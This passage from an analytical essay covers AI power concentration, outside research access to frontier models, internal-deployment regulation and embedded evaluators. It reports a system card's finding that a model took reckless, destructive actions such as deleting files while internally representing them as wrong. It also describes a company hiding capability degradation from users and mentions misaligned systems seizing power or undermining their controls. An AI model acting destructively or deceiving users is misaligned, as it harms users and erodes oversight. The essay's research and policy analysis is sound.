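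Oil states have turned out very differently from one another, though. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, just over $8,000 a year. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when Equatorial Guinea's rate was still 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that rulers who fear a revolt share more of the money. Norway developed differently because it was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil.

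These cases suggest that citizens can keep their share of the money if they have strong institutions before it arrives, or if they can threaten their rulers. AI could weaken that threat by making surveillance cheap and, eventually, by automating the use of force, so good institutions are the safer protection.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that people could lose power even if nobody sets out to take it. People influence the economy and the state deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also because both systems need them. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. In this account, both kinds of influence weaken as AI replaces human work. Companies that insist on human oversight lose to companies that do not. The winners then use their money to shape policy and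 public opinion, which makes the change harder to resist.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but have less and less say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The wealth funds that Sanders, OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed could prevent absolute disempowerment but would do much less about relative disempowerment, because people who live on a dividend have no work they could withhold to gain influence.

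All of this could happen without exclusive access. Employers might replace workers sooner if they could all buy a near-AGI system than if one developer kept it to itself. Restriction mainly affects who collects the income. When a few companies provide much of a government's revenue, they have unusual bargaining power, and officials have a strong reason to listen to them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out how people react. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse, but none that slows it down. The paper argues that people who felt threatened would organise, and that the conflict could redirect or reverse the process well before it was complete. This is a fair criticism, and the lawsuits and bills of 2026 are early examples of such a reaction. But opposition works best while people still have leverage,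 and a general strike is a serious threat only if the economy needs workers.

The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that these routes still depend on AI being misaligned (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) and are much less worrying than deliberate power-seeking. That comparison seems right for the next few years. The US labour market showed no widespread disruption by July 2026, so the gradual process has hardly begun and there is time to notice and correct it, much more than a coup would allow.

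### Objections to the coup argument

Competition between several developers is currently a strong protection. Anyone who misused Anthropic's best model would face opponents with models from OpenAI and Google that are nearly as good. But the rivals would have to learn of the misuse in time, and their models would help only if people such as investigators and election officials could use them. The protection would also disappear if one company's research pulled far ahead, or if a government took control of all the leading developers.

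Employees can refuse to take part, resign or talk to the press, and the sources in Mills's report show that some will talk. But their leverage depends on the company needing them, and it will need them less as AI takes over more of the research. They also cannot report abuses they do not see. Executives would find it much harder to abuse the company's models if many employees had access to them and the company recorded how executives used them.

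Companies have no armies, and the state can arrest their executives and cut off the power to their data centres. As long as the state's own forces do not depend on a company's software, even a brilliant model would not protect that company if it openly defied the government. This is a good reason to doubt that a corporate coup would succeed, but it does not reduce the risk from a head of government, who already commands those forces.

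Finally, technical leads have been short. Taking control of a country's institutions usually takes years, and a three-month lead would run out long before then. But a government that used a brief lead to win a disputed election, or to shut down its rivals' access to AI, could stay in office after other models caught up. A short lead is therefore better protection against outsiders, who have to build power from nothing, than against people who already hold it.

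Unlike plotters in the past, those relying on AI would also have to trust it, and developers themselves have struggled to control their most advanced internal models. A leader who replaced most human staff with AI would have few people left to keep it in check, so a misaligned system could take power for itself. This risk might deter cautious plotters, but anyone reckless enough to go ahead would put everyone else in greater danger.

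Together, the objections make a sudden takeover by company executives unlikely with the systems of late 2026. They are much less reassuring about an elected leader who already controls the security services and wants to stay in power.

### The opposite danger

Wide access carries a different political risk from exclusive access. As models like Mythos spread, fewer people and less expertise are needed to disrupt a country's infrastructure. A small group could cause chaos at a tense moment, such as a contested election. The group could not govern the country this way, but the chaos could give someone with troops an excuse to take over.

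Project Glasswing's head start for defenders reduces this danger, but it also let one company decide which organisations could prepare first. The EU's five months of negotiations for access to Mythos show why governments may come to see this as a question of sovereignty, since a state that needs a foreign company's permission to test its defences has lost some control over its security.

Exclusive access gives a large advantage to a few people, most of whom are publicly known and have a lot to lose, while wide access gives a smaller advantage to many people, including some whom nobody is watching, although defenders then have the same tools. The number of people with access matters a great deal to the risk of disruption by small groups. The risk of a lasting seizure of power depends more on whether the people with access also control a government, an army or a company on which both depend.

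Small groups could still gain access to a restricted model. Plotters who could never build one would have a strong reason to bribe, threaten or infiltrate the company that had it. The fewer companies that hold the best models, the more valuable each becomes as a target.

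## What outside researchers can still study

Holding a powerful AI company to account requires people outside it who understand its models. Academics, nonprofit groups and independent programmers do much of this work, but what they can find out depends on their access. Someone who can only send a model questions can study how it answers, but learning why it gives those answers, or where it got them, requires more access than companies usually give.

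### Levels of research access

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) investigated what access researchers need. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) matched types of access to research methods in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Black-box access lets a researcher send inputs and read outputs. White-box access gives full access to the system, including its weights and its activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a request. Grey-box access gives a limited view of the system's inner workings. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the company built the model and uses it.

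The table breaks these categories down further, with an example of a question for each.

| What the researcher gets | What it allows | A question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Sending prompts and reading answers | Does the model give worse legal advice to people who write in broken English? |
| Output probabilities | Seeing how likely each possible next word was | When the model refused a dangerous request, how close did it come to answering? |
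| Fine-tuning | Training the model further on new examples | Could someone cheaply bring back a dangerous skill that safety training had suppressed? |
| Internal activations | Observing what the model computes as it works | Does the model recognise a test even when it doesn't mention it? |
| Weights | Running, altering and keeping a full copy | Which parts of the model produce a behaviour, and would another team find the same in five years? |
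| Training data and records | Reading what went into the model | Had the model already seen the test questions? |

Researchers who can only query a model can't try every possible input, so they will miss a failure if they don't think of a prompt that triggers it. They also can't test the parts of a system separately, for example to find out whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it. Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

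Still, researchers need to query the system itself, because documents about a model can't replace evidence of how it behaves. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls this black-box access the minimum for an informative audit, because it provides that evidence and the same method works on any model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's analysis of its internal workings indicated that the model represented these actions as crossing a line while it was taking them. An outside researcher with only a subscription might see the model delete the wrong files, but would need access to its activations to investigate whether it represented the deletion as wrong.

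### Access in 2026

As far as the public knew in early 2024, outside auditors of the leading closed models had worked with queries and limited documentation. Some have since had deeper access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites government testers in the United States and Britain, and pilots with the nonprofits METR and Apollo Research. But it adds that outside access is often still limited to queries and dependent on the developer's discretion. In the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI also gave a few embedded evaluators access close to an employee's.

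Evaluators need information about a model and time to test it as well as access to it, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) treats these as separate requirements. An evaluator who gets full access a week before launch may not have time to use it. Around 40 experts from AI companies, evaluation groups and policy institutes met in May to work on a common framework. RUSI, the think tank that hosted the meeting, describes current arrangements as fragmented in its *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* and notes that the field has no shared working definition of access.

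By one measure, companies have also become less open about how they build models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition changed the questions and added companies, so the fall may exaggerate how much companies' behaviour changed. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about, and it is the hardest to investigate from outside.

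### Research that needs a public model

When a model stays inside a company, nobody else can repeat the company's measurements. Public models can also become impossible to study over time. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) points out that researchers learn from older models after newer ones come out, but that developers often withdraw the older ones. If a scientist publishes a result about a hosted model, others may therefore be unable to check it two years later.

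Outsiders also lose the chance to study how people use a model when it is kept internal. The developer of a public model holds the records of what people ask it, but researchers can interview users, run experiments with volunteers and collect examples of harm. The users of an internal model are the company's staff, who generally can't discuss their work.

Warnings also come later when a model is kept internal. Acharya and Delaney wrote in 2025 that the public, policymakers and outside auditors cannot see the dangers of internal models. By contrast, Amazon could test Fable 5's safeguards because it had the product, and the government acted on Amazon's report within three days of the model's launch.

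Criticism from people the company did not choose is the hardest thing to replace. A selected tester may be honest and still want to be selected again, and will usually test what the company asks about. The company can recruit experts in biology or hacking, but not for a problem it hasn't thought of. The users who found the instruction protecting Elon Musk and Donald Trump in Grok's system prompt did not need the company to select them.

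### Terms of service and safe harbours

Even a public model can be risky to study, because testing its safeguards often means breaking its rules. To find out whether a model will help with a phishing attack, a researcher has to ask it to. A company that monitors for misuse may mistake the researcher for a criminal and close the account.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes two voluntary commitments for AI companies. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would protect good-faith research in the public interest from legal action, provided the researchers followed established practice for disclosing security flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not close their accounts for doing the research. Researchers need both, because a company that has promised not to sue could still cut off their access halfway through a study.

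The proposed legal safe harbour depends on who decides what counts as good faith. Meta and Anthropic already offered such protections, but each reserved the decision to its own "sole discretion". Longpre and colleagues considered changing this the most important condition of a safe harbour. Otherwise, researchers whose findings embarrassed the company would have the most to fear. Anthropic's vetted cybersecurity programme, as revised in October 2026, still lets the company withdraw access at its sole discretion.

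Companies reasonably worry that criminals would pose as researchers. An independent reviewer could address much of this risk by approving projects in advance, though that would cause some delay. But a safe harbour protects people who already have access to a model, so it doesn't help someone who wants to study one that the company keeps in-house.

Governments had done little to fill the gap. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that the EU's AI Act required risk assessments but did not specify minimum conditions for outside research, and that British and American policies on the subject were not binding.

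### The hidden limits on Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic decided to make its best public model worse at helping people build frontier AI models, and not to tell them when this happened. Anthropic described the policy in the 319-page system card it published with Fable 5 on 9 June. The policy covered requests on topics such as AI chip design and the software that trains a model across many machines.

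Fable's other safeguards openly passed a request to Opus 4.8, but this one let Fable keep answering, only less effectively, and the user would see an ordinary answer. Under the original wording, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic might change the user's prompt, steer the model's internal activations or adjust a small part of the model through extra training.

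Anthropic said it imposed the restriction because Fable might help other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. The company's terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but they would not stop developers who were willing to break them. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice to the user, while flagged API requests would return a reason for the refusal. Anthropic had wanted to launch quickly, and it explained that a hidden safeguard can be narrower and quicker to build, whereas people can probe a visible one, so making it robust takes time (quoted in Willison, 2026). It kept the restriction itself, which Willison thought it should also have dropped.

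The hidden version made AI researchers' work less convenient and also threatened its validity. Suppose a university team had compared Fable with a rival model at writing training software. A low score might have meant that Fable was bad at this or that Anthropic had made it bad, and the team could not have told which. With the visible version, the team knows which answers to discard but still can't find out how good Fable is at the task.

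Few people were affected, but they included many of the independent experts on frontier models. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects that he could no longer trust the best model in his own field. According to Goldman, Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic was using its top model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, feared that AI research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease would suffer. The system card says that the classifiers have narrow targets and should not affect the vast majority of AI research, which makes harm to medical research less likely. But Anthropic expected the visible safeguard to block more harmless requests at first, so some researchers may have got less help after the reversal than before it.

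In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, argues that the real problem was that Anthropic "assumed the decision was theirs to make", rather than that it made a bad decision. He also writes that universities essentially cannot access state-of-the-art systems. This overstates the limits on use, since anyone could buy Fable, but it is close to the truth about access to its inner workings and to the resources needed to train anything like it.

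Anthropic's worry about a race between developers is serious, and a company is not obliged to help its competitors, but deceiving customers about the quality of an answer is much harder to defend. The episode became public only because Anthropic had disclosed the policy in its system card. Without that disclosure, researchers might have taken a long time to discover the weakened answers, since only 0.03% of traffic was affected.

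### How OpenAI's agents solved Navier–Stokes

Science done with unreleased models raises a different problem, because outsiders get the result but not the tool that produced it. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem is the best case to study, since the company described its method in some detail and another team was doing related work.

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations that describe fluid flow allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time, or "blow up". OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that on 1 September the company heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a $1 million reward. OpenAI had been training a powerful new model since late August and decided to try it on all the open ones. Groups of AI agents received different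 versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others that it can blow up.

The breakthrough came from work on an easier question. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents showed that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can blow up with no outside force. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result, and used Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. Partway through, they switched the agents to a newer version of the model. On 5 September, 88 hours after the start, a group of about 10,000 agents had proved that a fluid at rest can blow up under a smooth outside force. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours writing and checking the proof in Lean.

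The agents found the mathematics, but people chose the problems, moved the computing power and decided which intermediate results to share. An outsider would need the model, the computing power and much of this management to repeat the achievement.

### The credit dispute with Tristan Buckmaster

The rumours concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who were collaborating privately and had used Claude and Codex for most of a year. In August they proved that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force, a different result from OpenAI's on the same equations. They announced it on 7 September, hours before OpenAI announced its result, in papers that Buckmaster considered badly written because the two had to hurry.

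Both teams drew heavily on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid. The pair combined an infinite series of well-behaved solutions into one that blows up, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. By 2023 they had made this work for a version of the Euler equations, but only with an irregular outside force. The prize problem requires a smooth force, and the AI-assisted teams appear to have supplied that step. Buckmaster said that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics.

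Buckmaster had entered drafts into Codex throughout the project and asked OpenAI whether it had trained its new model on them. He says he got no answer. He also objected to how OpenAI proposed to share the credit. According to Willison, the company offered to wait for Buckmaster to publish first, or to let him write the paper about OpenAI's result, but would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because of his employer. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, called Buckmaster's allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*. Buckmaster said he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data and was not accusing anyone.

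OpenAI acknowledged that the pair had reached the Euler result with a smooth force first. It said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen their work, but that it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes its statement a day later that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the previous two months to have influenced the system in any way. That period includes the August breakthrough, the part most worth copying, but not the earlier months of drafts.

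No outsider can confirm OpenAI's account, though it may well be accurate, and the Madrid strategy was available to any model in the published literature. Comparing the two proofs would not settle the question, since similar arguments could come from the same published papers. Someone would have to examine the training data and the records of what the agents read, and outside researchers almost never get that kind of access.

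### What mathematicians can check without the model

Mathematicians don't need OpenAI's model to know that the proof is correct, because Lean has checked it. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians care about, which takes expertise but no special access. Results in most other fields are harder to check. If an unreleased model proposed a new drug, outsiders would have to run laboratory tests and clinical trials to find out whether it worked.

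Understanding a proof takes longer than checking it. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranks three November results by how well people had "digested" them. Buckmaster, Alpöge and Matei Coiculescu had a readable proof that the Euler equations blow up without an outside force. Buckmaster and Alpöge's similar proof for Navier–Stokes was clear in outline but needed a proper write-up. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis existed only as an enormous Lean file, and mathematicians were still trying to extract the strategy from it.

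Bad writing adds to this work. OpenAI released more than 700 research papers on 6 October. Calegari (2026) writes in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it* that they contain some tremendous ideas but are "atrociously written". The papers also broke the field's rules on attribution, and some were wrong. Calegari advises mathematicians to concentrate on what they control, such as hiring, publishing and training students.

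Outsiders can still compete, at least for now. Buckmaster and Alpöge made their August breakthrough using models available to paying customers, though Alpöge's job makes them an imperfect example of outsiders. In September a group at the California Institute of Technology published evidence of another blow-up in the Euler equations, this time without an outside force. *Stable Singularity of the Euler Equations on R^3 without forcing* (Anima on AI, 2026) describes how the group used a neural network trained to satisfy the equations, then refined the approximate answer so that mathematicians could put strict limits on the error. Researchers using such specialised methods need to know which problem to attack, but they don't need a frontier language model.

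Knowledge of which problems are hard for AI has become more difficult to get and to protect. Tao (2026) complained on the day of OpenAI's announcement that companies do not disclose their failures or how they reach their solutions, so nobody can tell which problems those are. OpenAI's announcement, for instance, gives totals for all the problems its agents attempted but describes only the successes. Descriptions of the failed attempts would help a doctoral student choose a thesis topic.

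Tao also worried that a mere rumour about a promising project can now set off a huge AI effort to finish it first. Mathematicians might respond by keeping their ideas to themselves, which would damage a long tradition of open science. Three days later, Tao and 24 other Fields Medallists signed a declaration saying that companies were harming mathematics by using its problems as a benchmark (Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (Koukoulopoulos, 2026) called on scientists to organise an institutional response instead of giving up.

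### Research budgets

Insiders would have more to spend on inference than outsiders even if everyone could use the same models. The table compares the $600 or more of inference that OpenAI's median researcher uses each day with some sums available to academics.

| Budget | Amount | Working days at $600 a day |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's standard grant of API credits to a researcher, as offered in recent years | Up to $1,000 | Less than 2 |
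| One year of a CAREER award at its usual minimum | $80,000 | 133 |
| Median OpenAI researcher, one year | $150,000 | 250 |
| OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile, one year | $1.75 million | About 2,900 |
| Navier–Stokes proof, at the public price of GPT-6 Astra | $6.5 million | About 10,800 |

The CAREER award is the US National Science Foundation's main grant for promising young faculty, and in most fields its minimum has been $400,000 over five years. It has to cover a student's pay and the university's overheads, so only part of it could be spent on AI. The last row comes from Willison's estimate that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI's agents produced across all problems would cost $15 million at list prices. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion of those tokens. An academic would have to pay list price, though OpenAI pays less than that for its own computing.

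Public programmes help a little. When the United States began piloting its national AI research resource in 2024, OpenAI pledged up to $1 million in model credits for research on safety and society. At $150,000 each, that would support fewer than seven people for a year.

A small budget limits some kinds of research more than others. A few hundred dollars will pay for a careful study of whether a model gives biased answers, but not for running thousands of agents to search for a rare failure or repeating a company's experiment at full scale. *Model access for third parties* argues that outsiders with the same access as insiders could direct billions of dollars' worth of AI labour towards making AI go well. They would also need someone to fund that labour.

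### Which research can vetted programmes serve?

Developers have three main reasons for limiting research access, and vetting addresses some better than others. They fear misuse of the model, which checking researchers' identity and purpose can make much less likely. They also fear theft of the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest letting researchers run any analysis they like through an interface that prevents copying, or having them work in a secure room under a legal agreement. Finally, developers don't want to help their competitors. Vetting doesn't solve this, because a legitimate research team, such as a university group that trains open models, may also be a rival.

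Vetted programmes suit research whose aims the developer shares. Security specialists can look for software flaws, biologists can work on subjects that the public model refuses to discuss, and evaluators can test for dangerous abilities. With deeper access, outsiders could also study a model's activations without taking a copy of the model. These programmes are poorly suited to investigating the developer's conduct, such as whether it trained on a customer's drafts, or to research that might help a rival.

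Access programmes for academics also work less smoothly than the number of awards suggests. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that offered academics AI models or computing power in September 2026. Nine stated who could apply, but seven reported nothing about whether recipients used their access or what resulted. Lavinda, a chemist, had received a 25-seat workspace for a research team and asked for permission to use it, as university policy required. Eighteen days later, the only reply was an automatic ticket. This is one case at one university, and the AI company did not cause the delay. But Anthropic has announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientists, who cannot use them for research while they wait for any permission their universities require.

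Six of the ten programmes did not state how long access would last. This may not matter to a security specialist looking for a flaw this week, but a doctoral student can't sensibly begin a three-year study of how a model's behaviour changes without knowing that the model and the permission to study it will remain available.

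## Rules and inspection for systems kept inside the company

Outside researchers can study a closed model only if its developer lets them, but a government can make inspection compulsory. However, most product laws apply only once a company sells something, and a model kept in-house may never be sold. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines laws and bills from 2025 in the European Union, California, New York and the US Congress, and finds gaps in how all of them treat such models.

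### Why rules tied to release miss internal use

When a company launches a model, regulators learn that it exists, can examine a fixed version of it, and soon hear from users about any problems. A company that keeps the model in-house can avoid all of this.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill two US senators introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced AI to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and would forbid them to deploy a system without complying. But the bill defines deployment as giving access "outside the custody of the developer", so the ban would never apply to an internal system. Officials could still request the files, but only if they knew the system existed. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could break the rules for years unless an employee reported it.

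Internal models also change more often than products do. Customers want software to behave consistently from week to week, while a company's own staff can retrain a model daily and connect it to more tools. If a company assesses a model in January, many small changes may make it far more capable by March, even though none was large enough to require a new assessment under the company's own criteria.

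Some other industries have better oversight because it covers the dangerous work as well as the product. The US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at power plants, and drug companies have to submit their plans before they test a medicine on people.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act applies when a company places an AI system on the market or puts it into service. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use" in the EU, so internal deployment there probably counts. The Act exempts systems that a company builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", but Kwon and Casper argue that using a system to speed up work on commercial models would not qualify.

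The rules for the underlying general-purpose model are less clear. They apply when a company places the model on the market. Under Recital 97, one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" if it is part of a system that the company has put into service. The recital excludes models used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that uses its best model to help design the next one could argue that this research is an internal process, but a regulator could answer that the next product depends on it. The courts have not yet settled the question.

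Frontier developers do most of their research in the United States, so a model that only their American staff use may fall outside the Act altogether.

The Act's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, goes further. Signatories have to assess serious risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including before release, and report serious incidents even if they never release the model. But they set their own risk tiers and decide whether a change is big enough to require a new assessment. They have to give regulators a detailed report on a model's capabilities and test results only when they place it on the market. Until then, regulators mainly receive a "high-level description" of the company's safety processes.

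### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The two state laws use nearly identical wording. Both require a developer to publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, which they define as making it available to a third party. Under both, a large developer must also explain how it assesses catastrophic risk "resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. It must review its assessments when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".

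Neither law defines "extensively". A company could claim that 50 researchers trying out a model for a month is not extensive use, even though those 50 people might do a great deal of research with a near-AGI system.

| | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of internal use | Probable, for use within the EU | Explicit, but "extensively" has no definition | The same, for models with a link to New York |
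| Routine reports on internal models | A general description of safety processes | Confidential risk summaries, normally every quarter | The same |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Set by the code | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Registration of developers | Not for internal models | None | Every two years |

The quarterly summaries are the most useful part of the state laws, because a regulator receives them without having to know what to ask for. But they omit the underlying test results, and neither law provides an independent way to check the summaries. New York's register lists the companies but not their internal models. The penalties are also small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

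These laws also have little to do with power concentration. The definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion of damage. An executive's secret use of a model to influence an election could fall outside that definition. SB 53, unlike the RAISE Act, protects whistleblowers, but only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed what the executive was doing might have to rely on other laws.

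### What has changed since January 2026

Kwon and Casper wrote just as SB 53 was coming into force. The European Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models was due to begin in August 2026, and the RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. There is therefore little evidence yet on how strictly regulators will interpret the unclear terms.

Oversight of internal systems has changed more in practice than in law. Anthropic's August risk report, which was voluntary, covered Model 2, a model the company had no plans to release. Officials have also restricted internal use once. In June, the US government's export order barred Anthropic's foreign staff from two models, but the government withdrew it after 18 days.

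In November, Amodei proposed a federal law to address the gap. Developers would have to assess the risks "each time they commence training or internal deployment" of a new frontier model, with no exception for limited use. The government could use a defined administrative process to block internal use as well as public release. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports this power even though nobody can yet measure the risks well enough to avoid contested decisions. Lifland's reason is that the alternative is to trust companies to judge their own activities.

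Congress has been debating whether a federal law should override state ones. Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), and both want companies to remain liable for the harm they cause even if they comply with the new law. If Congress instead replaced SB 53 with a law that covered only public releases, regulators would lose the quarterly summaries.

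### Apollo Research's five recommendations

In 2025, Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research proposed five measures that companies could adopt without waiting for a law. Many of the proposed restrictions would apply only if tests showed a model had a dangerous ability. In the table, a "scheming" model is one that secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend.

| Recommendation | What it involves | Main risk |
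|---|---|---|
| Scheming detection and control | Testing a model before staff use it, and restricting it if it might scheme or escape control | Loss of control |
| Internal usage policies | Deciding which employees and AI systems may use a model, and for what | Loss of control |
| Oversight frameworks | Having a technical team run the tests and a separate board decide on internal use | Loss of control |
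| Targeted transparency | Sharing capabilities, test results and access rules with cleared staff and government agencies | Power concentration |
| Disaster resilience plans | Preparing with governments for emergencies | Either, if the other measures fail |

Some of the measures against loss of control would also make a model harder to abuse. The oversight board would review daily use, audit who had access, and receive alerts about unusual activity. Stix and colleagues also suggest "coup evaluations", which would test whether a model could and would help someone seize power. These would be most useful on the unrestrained versions that developers keep for themselves, since the public version will probably refuse to help.

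Stix and colleagues want companies to adopt internal usage policies that give fewer people access to models as the models become more capable. These policies could make power concentration worse, because fewer employees would be able to notice misuse by executives.

An oversight board could consist of independent experts appointed by the company, or of government officials. The company might be able to dismiss or overrule the experts. OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but within days he was back and most of the directors were leaving. Government officials would be harder for the company to remove, but they would give the government a say over who uses the model, which is a risk if the government itself is abusing it.

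Transparency is also not enough by itself, because an agency that learns of a dangerous internal model needs the legal power to act. Stix and colleagues suggest that officials should be able to veto some decisions in high-stakes cases, but that veto depends on the company's consent as long as the scheme is voluntary.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer and can see much more than a regulator who reads quarterly summaries. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before launch comes too late. OpenAI's models, for example, attacked Hugging Face much earlier in development. Risk also depends on the company's controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. Apollo Research hoped to become an embedded evaluator when it published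 this, but the argument is sound.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun this kind of work. Six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require some redactions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). The company also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish.

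OpenAI's arrangement is more limited. In September, Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each with its own agreed scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. The project covers training, testing and internal deployment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for rewards.

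| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six from Apollo Research, plus teams from the other three |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo Research, six weeks for Transluce |
| Scope | The company's safety practices and risks in general | Specific questions agreed in advance |
| Right to publish | Yes, with no company veto | Yes, but OpenAI can request delays |
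| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Right to explain the limits | METR can disclose redactions and whether its findings depend on them | Apollo Research can explain the conditions and limits of its work |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) concluded that OpenAI's pilot appeared much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and the questions they would investigate, but thought OpenAI was retreating from its pledge. The company had no legal obligation to admit outsiders, and the pilot could still expand.

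METR published its first results from inside Anthropic on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the speed-up estimate for Anthropic. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because it "could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is legitimate, but outsiders would need evidence about how a company is speeding up its research to judge whether its lead is growing. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement as well as its honesty. A government agency could receive the full version in confidence, much as Stix and colleagues proposed.

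Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges argues that such ties would disqualify an accountant from auditing a client. METR is also small, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR could hire more people and separate itself from AI companies' staff, but only a law could give it a right to stay inside Anthropic. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have government backing.

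### Could they catch misuse by the company's own leaders?

Evaluators could probably detect some misuse by executives, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have asked them to look for it. At OpenAI, Apollo Research and Transluce are investigating the behaviour of models. METR's wider role at Anthropic includes checking training processes, so it might come across an attempt to train a secret loyalty into a model. But an executive could ask an unrestrained model for help with blackmail without changing its training, and the evidence would then be in the records of who used the model and what they asked.

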